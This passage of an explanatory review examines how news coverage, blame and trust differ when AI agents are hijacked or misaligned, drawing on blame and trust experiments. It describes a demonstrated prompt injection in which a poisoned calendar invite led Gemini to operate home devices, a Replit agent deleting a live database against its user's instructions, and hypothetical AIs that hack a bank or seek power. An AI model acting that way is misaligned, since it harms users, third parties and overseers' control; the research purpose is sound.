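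Such data would show how often stories that use the word "rogue" are about hijacked systems rather than misaligned ones. Suppose a year had 60 hijackings and 20 cases of misalignment, and journalists used the word for 10% of the hijackings and 60% of the misalignment cases. It would appear in 6 stories about hijackings and 12 about misalignment, so one in three stories using it would be about a hijacking. If journalists used it for 30% of the hijackings instead, there would be 18 such stories, and a reader who took "rogue" to mean misaligned would be wrong more often than right. Researchers could also use the data to test the prediction about signal value, by comparing how many outlets covered hijackings and misalignment cases that did similar harm.

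Two examples from 2025 show how headlines would be coded. In August, *Wired* reported in a headline that "Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite" to take over a smart home. The hackers were security researchers demonstrating an attack by hiding instructions in a calendar invitation. When a user asked Gemini, Google's AI assistant, about upcoming events, it read the invitation and operated devices in the home. In July, *Fortune* had run the headline "AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database in 'catastrophic failure'". The tool, an agent from the coding platform Replit, had deleted live data although its user had told it to make no changes. Nobody reported an attacker. Replit's response included separating test databases from live ones.

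| What the coders record | *Wired* headline | *Fortune* headline |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the main verb | Hackers | The AI tool |
| Cause given | Hijacking | None |
| Certainty about the cause | Stated as fact | Not applicable |
| Words implying that the AI made a choice | None | None |
| Cause on record | Prompt injection, in a demonstration | Misalignment, with weak separation of test and live data |
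| Result | Correct cause | Incomplete |

The two headlines show why coders should record the kind of incident separately from its size. The *Wired* headline is right about the cause, but someone who read no further could think that criminals had broken into a stranger's home. The *Fortune* headline doesn't give a cause, so a reader could assume it was a hacker, a bug or a machine with a will of its own. Its most alarming words are in quotation marks because they came from the agent, which had described its own action as a catastrophic failure. Coders would therefore need another column to record whose description of the event the headline repeats. Neither headline confuses hijacking with misalignment, and two examples chosen for illustration cannot show how common that confusion is.

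## Experiments on who is blamed when people and AI cause harm together

A reader who gets the wrong cause from a news story may then blame the wrong party. Psychologists have studied how people move from identifying a cause to assigning blame since the 1950s, and several teams have now included AI systems in their experiments. Typically, volunteers read a short account of some harm and rate how much each party caused it or deserves blame for it. The results show fairly well how people judge an AI that followed a criminal order and one that chose a criminal method itself, but much less about how they judge an AI that an outsider has hijacked.

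### What theories of blame predict

Attribution theory is the study of how ordinary people explain behaviour. Fritz Heider, who founded it, distinguished causes inside the actor, such as ability or intention, from causes outside, such as bad luck or pressure from somebody else. Bernard Weiner later added stability (whether the cause will still be there next time) and controllability (whether somebody could have prevented it). If a student fails an exam through lack of talent, the cause is internal and stable, but the student could not control it. Laziness is also an internal cause, but the student could control it, so a teacher will probably blame the lazy student more.

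These ideas apply differently to the hijacked and the misaligned office assistant. In the hijacking, the main cause was outside the assistant, and the stranger who hid the instruction controlled it. Readers might also think the cause unstable, since it seems to depend on the stranger coming back, although the weakness that let the trick work is still there. When the assistant chose to send the contracts to a translator, the cause was internal and stable because it lay in the model itself. Controllability is harder to judge in that case because Heider and Weiner were writing about people, and their theories do not settle whether readers will see the assistant or its developer as having been in control.

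The psychologist Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, divided control into three kinds, each a matter of degree. Volitional behaviour control is high when actors freely choose what they do and low when they act by accident or under compulsion. Causal control is the actor's own impact on the harm. Volitional outcome control depends on whether the actor wanted the consequences and foresaw how they would come about. Applied to the assistant, with a third version added in which it has a hostile goal of its own, the model looks like this:

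| Kind of control | Hijacked by a hidden instruction | Misaligned, with a harmless goal | Misaligned, with a hostile goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over its behaviour | Low, since a stranger directed it | High, since it picked the method | High |
| Over the cause of the harm | Shared with the stranger | High | High |
| Over the outcome | Low, since only the stranger wanted a leak | Low to moderate, since it wanted a translation | High, since it wanted the harm |

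The hijacked assistant should therefore attract the least blame and the hostile one the most.

Alicke thought people react at once to the harm and to whoever was involved, rather than working calmly through such a table. They then tend to review the evidence in a way that supports their reaction, which Alicke calls blame validation. They may exaggerate how much control a disliked party had, or accept weaker evidence against it. Alicke also suggests that people blame by default and often make too little allowance for mitigating circumstances. If this applies to AI, someone who hears that an assistant leaked contracts, and learns days later that a hidden email made it do so, will withdraw only part of the blame. The experiments described below cannot test that prediction, because their participants learned about the harm and its cause at the same time.

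### Who chose to hack the bank

The most relevant experiments are in Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026). Its five studies use versions of one story. In most of the studies, a powerful AI used by millions of people has an exchange with a user called Henry Brown, then breaks into hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, costing the bank and its clients millions of dollars. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the result. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without that party. Each party had its own scale, so participants could blame one more without blaming another less.

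In Study 1, which had 50 participants, Brown asked the AI only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decided by itself that hacking was the best way. On average, participants rated the AI's blame at 78.4 and Brown's at 45. When they explained their ratings in their own words, 26% of the responses mentioned intent or foreseeability, 20% mentioned autonomy and 18% mentioned breaking a norm.

Study 2 compared that story with two others. In one, Brown was a malicious user who explicitly told the AI to get money by infiltrating accounts at the bank. In the other, he told the AI about his political projects and his hope of funding a campaign, but gave it no instruction. His remarks set off what the story described as power-seeking behaviour. The AI inferred that money would increase its influence over society and hacked the bank to get some.

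| Version of the story | Type of harm | Blame for user | Blame for AI | Causal rating, user | Causal rating, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | Misuse | 86.7 | 47.4 | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | Misalignment, harmless goal | 49.7 | 73.7 | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| AI seeks power and chooses to hack | Misalignment, goal of its own | 49.4 | 73.2 | 48.0 | 78.1 |

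The first two versions differ mainly in who thought of the crime. The AI does the same thing to the bank in both, but participants rated the AI's blame 26 points higher and the user's 37 points lower when the AI chose the method. Participants clearly distinguished misuse from misalignment when they knew from the story which it was.

These results also differ from a common pattern in judgements about people. In earlier work by Cheung and colleagues, which Carro and Lagnado cite, one person instigated a harmful act and another carried it out, and participants generally saw the second person as the cause. When an AI carried out the order, participants put more blame on the person who gave it. Carro and Lagnado suspect that this is because a person can refuse a criminal order, whereas an obedient AI seems more like part of a mechanism that passes on someone else's decision. They did not measure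 how much control participants thought the AI had, so this explanation remains a guess. The AI also received a blame score of 47.4, which is high if participants saw it as only part of a mechanism.

Participants hardly distinguished the AI in the power-seeking version from the one that took a criminal shortcut to a harmless goal. This is surprising because specialists would regard the two as different kinds of problem. Blocking the route to the bank might be enough to stop the shortcut, but an AI that seeks influence has reason to look for another route. The result also fits poorly with Alicke's model. *Causal deviance and the ascription of intent and blame*, by Rogers, Alicke and colleagues, describes the model as predicting that information about an actor's character, motives or desires strongly affects blame.

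The lack of a clear difference has several possible explanations. People may think an AI has no character for a bad motive to reveal, or robbing a bank may be so serious that the reason for it adds little blame. The study may also have been too small to detect a modest difference. The groups had only 56 and 52 people, and their ratings varied widely, so the true gap in the AI's blame could be as much as about 11 points in either direction.

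Brown's own scores are another reason to interpret the results cautiously. He scored 49.7 for requesting money and 49.4 for talking about his political hopes, although only the first was an instruction. Some participants may have thought that confiding in the AI was reckless. Others may have chosen the middle of the scale because they were unsure, in which case the differences between scores are more informative than the scores themselves.

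When people assign blame, they most likely care a lot about who chose the bad means and much less about whether the goal was harmless or hostile. If so, a news report that misrepresents an AI's shortcut as an attempt to gain power may not much change how readers divide blame, even if it frightens them. Misrepresenting a hijacking as the AI's own choice would matter more, because blame seems to depend most on who chose the means.

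### Swapping the roles, adding a developer and dividing the machine

In Study 3, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles to test whether people judge humans and AI systems alike for the same conduct. The AI gave the instruction and Brown hacked the bank. In one version the AI told him to infiltrate the accounts, and in the other it told him only to generate money quickly and he thought of the crime himself. The blame scores can be compared with those from Study 2.

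| Part played | Blame when a human played it | Blame when an AI played it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 86.7 | 57.3 |
| Hacked the bank on orders | 87.1 | 47.4 |
| Asked only for money | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| Chose to hack the bank | 93.9 | 73.7 |

In each part, the human got 20 to 40 points more than the AI. People blamed the AI that chose to hack more than a man who had made an innocent request, but less than a man who made the same criminal choice. Its high score therefore does not mean that people judge machines more harshly than humans.

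The comparison is less clean than it looks in the table because Carro and Lagnado recruited the two samples separately instead of assigning people at random to one study or the other. They also described the AI as "rogue" in the version where it ordered the hacking, but not in the version where it asked only for money. The order probably explains most of the gap between 57.3 and 25.9, but the label could have contributed, and the two effects cannot be separated with these data.

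Study 4 added the company that had developed the AI. In the misuse version, the developer had learned from security tests that the system could identify banking infrastructure and suggest ways to attack it, but released the system anyway to beat competitors. In the misalignment version, the developer had not tested the system adequately, and Brown had left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping.

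| Version | Blame for user | Blame for AI | Blame for developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| AI chooses to hack | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

When the AI chose the crime, these participants blamed the developer more than the AI. They did not see the "responsibility gap" that worries some legal scholars, in which an AI acts so independently that nobody answers for the harm. They blamed Brown less than participants in Study 2 had (36.4 against 49.7), even though he had now neglected to watch the system. The AI's blame score fell from 73.7 to 68.5, a difference small enough to be chance. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human actor affects how people judge the other humans but not how they judge the AI.

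The evidence for that conclusion is thin, though it may be right. The fall in the user's blame only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Carro and Lagnado tested whether the developer's presence affected the user and the AI differently, they found no significant difference for blame. In the misuse version, adding the developer made no detectable difference to how much the user or the AI was blamed.

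The developer's scores also bear on the idea that a company will face more anger over a known vulnerability than over behaviour that surprised it. The developer who knew of the danger scored 77.8 and the one who had not tested properly scored 82.2, but the difference was not significant. Participants apparently judged inadequate testing as harshly as carrying on despite a known danger, even though they rated the developer who knew as better able to foresee the harm (80.8 to 61.7). However, neither developer had been careful, and the scenario with the developer who knew also included a malicious user, who could have drawn some of the anger. The study therefore doesn't show how people would judge a company that had tested thoroughly and was still surprised.

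In Study 5, the AI had two parts. A language model turned Brown's request into steps, and an "agentic tool" with access to the necessary resources carried them out. When Brown ordered the hacking, his blame rating was 92.9, the model's was 48.1 and the tool's was 49.7. When the AI chose to hack, Brown's rating was 28.2, the model's was 69.9 and the tool's was 79.3. Compared with Study 2, describing the AI in more detail lowered the user's blame rating by more than 20 points, although his actions were the same.

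The tool's higher score would puzzle an engineer, who would look for the fault in the model because it interpreted the request and directed the tool to hack the accounts. Participants seem to have given extra weight to the component that carried out the hack. In a prompt injection, too, the language model mistakes a stranger's text for an instruction, while the tool that sends the files may work as designed. A story that describes only the sending could lead readers to blame the wrong component as well as the wrong culprit.

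### How far the bank studies can be trusted

The gap between misuse and misalignment is the firmest result, because it is large and appears in Studies 2, 4 and 5 with different participants. The smaller differences deserve less confidence. Carro and Lagnado recruited English speakers in Britain and the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and they used one crime throughout. Nobody knows whether the pattern would hold for leaked contracts or a deleted database, which are less like an ordinary robbery.

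The reporting also contains errors. Carro and Lagnado report recruiting 159 people for Study 2, but the three final groups add up to 162. Study 3 had 160 participants, but some of its statistical tests imply 168. The results printed under Study 4 in the main text belong to Study 5, although the appendix has the right ones. Mistakes of this size could hardly produce the large reversal between the first two versions of Study 2, but they could matter for results close to the threshold, such as the developer's effect on the user.

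Every version also began by stating that investigations had "confirmed" what happened. Readers of real news rarely have such confirmation. The motive behind the Hugging Face break-in, for example, is still contested. The studies measure how people assign blame once they accept a cause, not how they choose among competing causes.

### Where the AI's blame goes

An AI cannot pay compensation or go to prison, so it matters whether blaming it lets somebody else off. Whether it does depends partly on how researchers ask about blame. Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports experiments on moral wrongs involving AI, in which people blamed an AI more when they saw it as having a humanlike mind. According to *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, Scimex's news summary of the research, participants who had to divide a fixed amount of blame then gave the company a smaller share, while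 those who rated each party separately did not blame the company any less.

Carro and Lagnado used separate ratings, whereas courts often have to divide fault among the parties. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, gave this task to 199 Americans acting as jurors. Each read two of four stories in which generative AI contributed to an unintended harm, such as a fake kidnapping or a loss of data. They first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the AI's user and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

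In the first round, 36% of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI. Often, not all of that fault later moved to the deploying company. In between 27% and 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the user or the victim, depending on how Nguyen and colleagues calculated it. The range is wide because when a juror changed several percentages at once, there was no record of which party received the AI's share.

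Even a small shift in blame can be expensive for a victim. If a jury finds the victim 1% at fault for a $100,000 loss, the victim can still recover $99,000 under comparative negligence, but nothing under contributory negligence, an alternative rule in American law. A jury that believes an AI acted on its own, when somebody had hijacked it, might shift fault to people who had nothing to do with the attack. Nguyen and colleagues did not test that situation, and their participants answered individually online, without deliberating as a jury.

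### Mixed results from self-driving cars

Researchers have studied blame for automated driving longer than blame for AI agents, and their findings are mixed. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado gave 198 people six stories about a driver's mistake that led to a crash. Participants blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes, but were more lenient toward both when the situation was complex.

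In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues told 786 Americans about a car with two drivers, one who steered and one who monitored and could step in. Each driver could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine drove together and both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

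In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2024) offer a possible explanation for some of this variety. They showed 206 people in Britain six road incidents, with either an autonomous system or an experienced human at the wheel, and told them that the driver had a perfect safety record. Participants blamed the autonomous system more in five of the incidents. They blamed the human more in the sixth, which involved a bus, where an alert driver could have guessed that passengers getting off were likely to cross the road.

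Zhang and colleagues suspected that people expect computers to react quickly to sudden danger and humans to be better at reading a situation as it develops, and that they blame each kind of driver for failing at its expected strength. In a second experiment with 200 people, they varied how clear the warning signs were. For example, a pedestrian about to step into the road faced towards the traffic in one version and away from it in the other. Participants tended to blame the human more when the signs were clear and the machine more when they were weak. This result supports the explanation, but the effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in blame.

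If the same principle applies to AI agents, blame for a hijacking will depend on whether people think an AI should notice a trick. A human secretary would probably be suspicious if a stranger emailed to ask for every contract. Readers who expect a clever AI assistant to be at least as suspicious may blame it heavily for obeying. Those who know why prompt injection works may blame it less and ask instead why the company let it send files.

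A robot's autonomy can also affect how much people blame it. *Who is responsible* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) describes an experiment by Furlough and colleagues in which participants blamed a non-autonomous robot about as much as they blamed environmental factors, but blamed an autonomous one almost as much as a human. The review also cites a study with the opposite tendency, in which people held partners with less apparent agency more responsible. In mental health care, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado's *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* asked 298 people to judge AI and human therapists after a bad outcome. Carro and Lagnado summarise the ratings as fairly similar for both.

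Regarding a machine as a mere tool does not reliably lead people to blame its maker. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) analyzes 238 comments in which participants explained their ratings. Those who wrote that a vehicle is a technical object, and so should not be blamed, tended to hold both the driver and the manufacturer less responsible. Some people apparently conclude that nobody is to blame if the machine is not.

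### Whether human-like wording changes blame

Critics of AI coverage often object to verbs that make AI sound human. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability*, a Brookings article, warns that headlines in which AI systems "lie", "scheme" or "want" things may imply agency that does not exist, and that such language in policy can blur responsibility. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), an analysis of news language, found that expressions such as "AI said" became markedly more common after ChatGPT's release. So far, the measured effects of such wording on people's judgement are small.

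*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) reports an experiment on a single incident, in which an AI called Dr. A.I. recommended a dangerous home cure, several people went to hospital and one died. In one version, the AI was the grammatical actor and "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the recommendation "was generated by" the AI. The final sample of 122 students rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100.

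The AI's average responsibility rating was 49.9 when it was the grammatical actor and 49.1 when it was not. However, in a statistical model that accounted for experience with AI, the active wording raised the AI's rating among less experienced students only. The same type of model indicated that the active wording lowered the company's rating, but the company's raw average was slightly higher with that wording, at 72.1 against 69.3. Averages are a poor guide here because the ratings clustered at 0, 50 and 100, but results that depend this much on the method of analysis need a larger study to confirm them. The active version also included the phrase "made an error", so the two versions differed in what they implied about fault as well as in grammar.

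Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran a larger test with 815 Americans. Four groups read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, in humanlike or plain wording. The humanlike version of one passage stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility in short cases of harm.

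Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which can provide evidence for the absence of an effect as well as for its presence:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is an effect / probability of the data if there is none

A factor of 10 means the data are ten times as probable if the effect exists as if it does not, and a factor of one tenth means the reverse. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect of humanlike wording on the responsibility assigned to any of the three parties. For language models alone, which are closest to today's AI agents, the result was inconclusive for the user and the AI.

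A fifth group, of 97 people, read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI in one session. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing, but their views of how responsible users and developers are for harm hardly changed. Alarm about AI may be partly separate from judgements of responsibility for a particular incident.

The 26-point difference in the AI's blame between the first two versions of Carro and Lagnado's Study 2 is much larger than these effects. The outcomes and samples differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the contrast makes sense because Carro and Lagnado changed what had happened, whereas the wording experiments kept the events nearly the same and changed how the text described them. An editor who wants readers to blame the right party should probably state the cause correctly before worrying about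 the verbs.

Headlines may be an exception. Participants in the wording experiments read a paragraph or several pages, which gave them much more information than the verbs alone. Someone who sees only "AI tool leaks confidential contracts" isn't told the cause, and may blame the tool because it is the subject of the sentence. Hou and colleagues also point out that effects too small to detect after one session could build up over years of reading. There is no good evidence yet for either possibility.

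### The comparison nobody has made

No published experiment appears to compare a hijacked AI agent with a misaligned one while keeping the harm the same. The most similar studies examine trust and blame after cyberattacks on driverless cars. In Carro and Lagnado's work, the closest case is Brown, the malicious user who ordered the hacking. But Brown had ordinary access to the AI, whose job was to follow its users' instructions, while a hijacker is not a legitimate user. A hijacking also involves an innocent user, whose own assistant is used against them.

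These differences could raise or lower the AI's blame from the 47.4 it got for obeying Brown. Readers might excuse an assistant that a criminal had deceived, or they might think it worse for an assistant to obey a stranger than its own user. The hijacker is also often anonymous, so people who want somebody to blame may blame the company because they can identify it.

A simple experiment could test how the cause of a leak affects who is blamed for it. Everyone would read the same account of leaked contracts, except for one passage that would vary the cause: a hidden instruction, a dishonest employee, a shortcut taken to get a translation, a hostile goal or a mistaken permission. Participants would rate the blame due to the assistant, its user, the outsider, the company and the developer on separate scales, then divide 100% of the blame among them, because the two methods can give different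 answers. They would also choose a remedy, which would show whether people who mistake the cause support the wrong one. Another group could read about the leak first and the hidden instruction later, to test Alicke's prediction that people continue to assign blame after learning of an excuse.

The groups would have to be larger than those in Study 2. If ratings vary about as much as they did there, with a standard deviation of roughly 30 points, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference is:

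n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² / 10² ≈ 141

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. A study of five causes would therefore need about 700 people, fewer than Hou and colleagues recruited.

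## Experiments on trust after a cyberattack

Trust, unlike blame, depends on what people expect to happen next. Someone who hears that an AI assistant leaked a company's contracts may never have to decide who was at fault, but may well have to decide whether to let a similar assistant read their own files. Psychologists have run several experiments on how trust changes after a cyberattack. Most used simulated self-driving cars, so the results apply only indirectly to chatbots and AI agents.

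### When trust ought to fall

Trust calibration is how closely people's trust in a system matches its reliability. When calibration is poor, people may trust a sound system too little to keep using it or rely too much on a faulty one. An incident should therefore lower trust only to the extent that it is evidence the system will fail again, which depends on what caused the incident.

If a stranger hijacked the office assistant through a software hole that the company has since closed, the leak is weak evidence about what the assistant will do tomorrow. It is somewhat stronger evidence about the company, since a firm that overlooked one hole may have overlooked others. But if the assistant sent the contracts to a translator because it had learned in training to get around obstacles, every copy of the model may have the same tendency, including copies that have never leaked anything. Customers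 should then trust all of them less until the developer has retrained the model and tested it again.

Prompt injection is an exception because developers cannot fully prevent it. A company can block the hidden instruction that caused one leak, but the next attacker can word it differently. Customers therefore have good reason to stay wary of any assistant that reads outside text and can act on it. The attacker's arrest should reassure them less than a change that stops the assistant from sending files while it is reading a stranger's email.

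People who mistake a repaired hijacking for misalignment may abandon an assistant that is now as safe as its competitors. If they instead mistake misalignment for a hijacking, they may go back to the assistant as soon as the company announces that it has shut out the hackers. The second mistake is probably worse, because the real fault is still there and nobody is looking for it.

Research on how people regain trust in each other also emphasizes the cause of the breach. In *The Role of Causal Attribution Dimensions in Trust Repair*, Tomlinson and Mayer (2009) applied Weiner's theory of causes to broken trust. They argued that whether a cause is internal, controllable and stable explains when an offender needs to repair trust and how to do it. Tomlinson, Nelson and Langlinais (2021) tested a related model in two experiments, reported in *A cognitive process model of trust repair*. Victims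 who received an extensive apology were more likely to think the cause would not recur, so they saw the offender as fairer and extended more trust. Compensation and structural change worked through the same steps. If people reason about AI in this way, an account that gets the cause wrong will also mislead them about whether the problem will come back.

### A self-driving car with a failing dashboard

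*Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles* (Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on trust after an attack. It reports three online experiments led from Cardiff University. The first had 163 usable participants in Britain, the second had another 155 in Britain, and the third had 155 in Japan. The researchers picked the Japanese group from 545 recruits to match the second British group in age, gender and attitudes to self-driving cars.

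Participants first read a review of "Vehicle X", a driverless car, with star ratings for ten features such as comfort and safety. Only the "cyber" rating, which represented how well the car could prevent, detect and respond to an attack, differed between participants. It was 0.8, 3.0 or 4.8 stars out of five. Participants then watched an animated journey from inside the car, which came up behind a bus five times and overtook it only when this was safe. At the fifth bus, a warning beeped and the dashboard began to flash and move erratically. The researchers explained that a cyberattack had caused this.

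After rating their trust, participants read four statements about what the company did next. Some learned that it had carried out a recovery plan, isolated the incident, reported it promptly to the authorities, and informed and compensated its customers. The others learned that it had no recovery plan and had failed to take the other steps. Participants used scales from 0 to 100 to rate their trust and their agreement with statements about blame.

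| Average score | First experiment (UK) | Second (UK) | Third (Japan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the vehicle before the journey | 80 | 76 | 66 |
| Trust in the vehicle at the end | 34 | 32 | 36 |
| – after a good response | 44 | 38 | 44 |
| – after a bad response | 25 | 26 | 28 |
| Trust in the company after a good response | 48 | 38 | 48 |
| Trust in the company after a bad response | 18 | 20 | 27 |
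| "Company most to blame" after a good response | 56 | 57 | 49 |
| "Company most to blame" after a bad response | 70 | 71 | 58 |

In the first experiment, trust in the vehicle fell by 1.99 standard deviations; psychologists usually regard 0.8 as large. Trust in the company fell from 70 to 33, or 1.51 standard deviations. Both ratings dropped steeply before participants learned how the company had responded. *The Effects of Cyber Readiness and Response on Human Trust* (Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and Morgan, 2023) reported the same steep drop in an earlier pilot with 54 participants who provided usable data.

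A good response limited the damage in all three experiments, although it left trust in the vehicle far below its starting point. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues measured the size of this effect with partial eta squared:

partial eta squared = variation due to the effect / (variation due to the effect + unexplained variation)

The figure for trust in the company was 0.29 in the first experiment and 0.17 in the other two combined. For trust in the vehicle, the figures were 0.12 and 0.08. The company's conduct therefore mattered more for trust in the company than for trust in its car. This makes sense because prompt reports and compensation are better evidence about a firm's management than about its software.

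The effect on blame was smaller, at 0.06 and 0.05, and harder to justify. The statement was about who was most to blame for the *occurrence* of the attack, which the company's later conduct could not have caused. One explanation is Alicke's blame validation, prompted here by dislike of that conduct. But participants may also have reasoned that a firm without a recovery plan had probably neglected its defences too. The results cannot separate these explanations. In the first experiment, people in every group tended to agree that the company could have been better prepared, with group averages from 73 to 89, even when the car had a 4.8-star security rating.

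Preparation had a weaker, less consistent effect. In the first experiment, a better security rating raised initial trust in the company but not in the car, and it made no detectable difference after the attack. Some participants said they had not understood what "cyber" meant, and participants overall ranked it last of the ten features. For the second and third experiments, the researchers added a short definition of each feature. "Cyber" rose to fifth place in both countries, and a better rating now raised initial trust in both the car and the company (partial eta squared 0.08 and 0.11).

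After the attack, people in Britain trusted a badly prepared company much less than people in Japan did. Final trust in a company rated 0.8 stars averaged 17 in Britain and 37 in Japan. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues suggest that individualist and collectivist cultures differ in how much they tolerate an organisation's failures, but they did not measure this.

### How far the distrust spread, and whether it was deserved

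If an attack on one car exposes a weakness that only that car has, people should not lose trust in other makes, and participants mostly did not. In the first experiment, trust in self-driving cars generally rose slightly, from 37 to 41, although willingness to use one fell from 50 to 43. People who read about a bad response trusted other self-driving cars less than those who read about a good one. In the second and third experiments, that difference was too small to rule out chance, but a bad response still made people slightly less willing to use any self-driving car.

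Participants in the first experiment initially rated their trust in self-driving cars in general at only 37 points. After reading a review of Vehicle X, but before the journey began, they rated their trust in it at 80. Their final rating of 34 was close to the general starting level, so part of the fall may be the loss of confidence that the review's star ratings had created a few minutes earlier. In the other two experiments, final trust in Vehicle X was roughly ten points below the general starting level, so the attack probably did some harm beyond removing that confidence.

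It is impossible to tell whether a score of 34 was too low, because nothing in the four statements revealed whether the company had found and fixed the vulnerability. Participants had good reason to distrust the car if they assumed it was still vulnerable, and less if they assumed it had been fixed. The experiments measured how much people trusted the vehicle but had no true level of reliability to compare that trust with, so they are not evidence about calibration. They also had no group that saw the same flashing dashboard but was told the cause was an ordinary fault, so some or all of the fall in trust could have come from watching the car's instruments fail.

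### Attacks compared with ordinary faults

Malfunctions reduce trust even when no one has attacked the system. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) describes a study by Mishler and Chen of 122 people, whose trust dropped significantly after an automated car malfunctioned and after it asked the driver to take over. An experiment therefore has to include both an attack and a malfunction to measure the added effect of an attack.

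Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023), in *Under pressure*, ran such an experiment in a driving simulator at Coventry University. Thirty-seven people completed three motorway drives in a car that could drive itself, and did a word search on the way. One drive was uneventful. In another, the turn signals failed to come on when the car overtook. In the third, a message on the car's screen addressed the driver by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin to protect their personal data. The car drove equally well in all three.

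Trust scores on the questionnaire did not differ significantly between the drives. Six people took back control after the missing signals and nine after the ransom demand, a difference that could easily be chance. The only clear difference was in the word search, which 32 people went back to after the missing signals and 24 after the ransom demand. Payre and colleagues conclude that the attack damaged trust more than the fault did. *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays*, a conference paper that appears to cover the same experiment, also reports lower trust after both failures, especially after the ransom demand.

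The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. A driver might abandon a word search because a ransom note is interesting, or because it blocks the screen, without trusting the car less. The ransom note was also much easier to notice than the missing signals. Of the six people who took over after the missing signals, only one reported noticing that they were missing, so the experiment mostly compared a problem people saw with one they didn't.

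*Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions* (Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern that fits this interpretation. Fifty people took three rides in a simulated robo-taxi. One ride was normal, on another an attacker secretly changed the route, and on the third the passenger's tablet locked and showed a ransom message demanding payment to resume the trip.

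| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Normal ride | Secret change of route | Ransom message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.42 | 2.79 | 2.62 |
| Perceived safety | 3.78 | 2.64 | 2.29 |
| Willingness to use the service | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.92 |

Trust was lower after both attacks than after the normal ride, but did not differ significantly between them. The route changed without any notice that someone had interfered, so passengers could have taken the change for a navigation fault. If many did, an unexplained fault reduced trust in the taxi about as much as an announced attack. However, Alam and colleagues did not report what passengers thought caused the detour, and most of the sample were under 31 and had a postgraduate degree.

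Whether trust returns once a system works again matters more for calibration than the initial drop in trust. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues cite a simulator study by Lim and colleagues (2024) in which trust fell sharply after a cyberattack and recovered only partly, even after the car was driving without errors again. Lingering distrust may be a mistake if somebody has fixed the vulnerability. But a few minutes of error-free driving are poor evidence of a fix, because a car that is still vulnerable also drives normally until it is attacked again. Similarly, a misaligned assistant works normally on any day when the translation tool is working.

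### Incompetence and dishonesty

The car experiments did not test how people respond when a machine does harm because of its own aims, without an attacker. Research on trust between people offers a rough guide. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment in which 200 students watched a filmed job interview with an accountant who, according to her former employer, had filed a tax return that understated a client's income. One version of the film attributed this to poor knowledge of the tax code, a failure of competence, and the other to a deliberate act, a failure of integrity. The accountant then either apologised or denied responsibility.

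An apology generally worked better when the job candidate was accused of incompetence, and a denial worked better when she was accused of dishonesty. This pattern was clearest in ratings of her integrity, weaker in decisions about whether to hire her and what work to give her, and absent from ratings of her competence.

Kim and colleagues explain the result by what people infer from a single act. Most people believe that a competent person can sometimes perform badly, so they partly discount one poor performance. They also believe that an honest person does not cheat, so a single dishonest act seems enough to show that someone is dishonest. Admitting to incompetence therefore does little damage and suggests that the person will improve, whereas admitting to dishonesty confirms that the person can't be trusted. A second experiment tested how trust recovered once the person's guilt or innocence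 was revealed. It recovered better if a guilty person had apologised and if an innocent one had denied the charge.

Kim, Dirks and colleagues (2006) ran a later experiment with 189 students, reported in *When More Blame is Better than Less*. The accountant apologised in every version, but she blamed herself in some and outside circumstances in others. Blaming herself repaired trust better after a failure of competence, while blaming circumstances repaired it better after a failure of integrity.

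A hijacked assistant is like the accountant who did not know the tax code, because it failed to recognise a trick. The sentence "The AI chose to leak the files" makes the assistant sound more like the accountant who cheated. If people judge AI the way they judge accountants, one report of misalignment should do more lasting damage to trust than one report of hijacking, and a company could limit the damage by pointing to an outside attacker.

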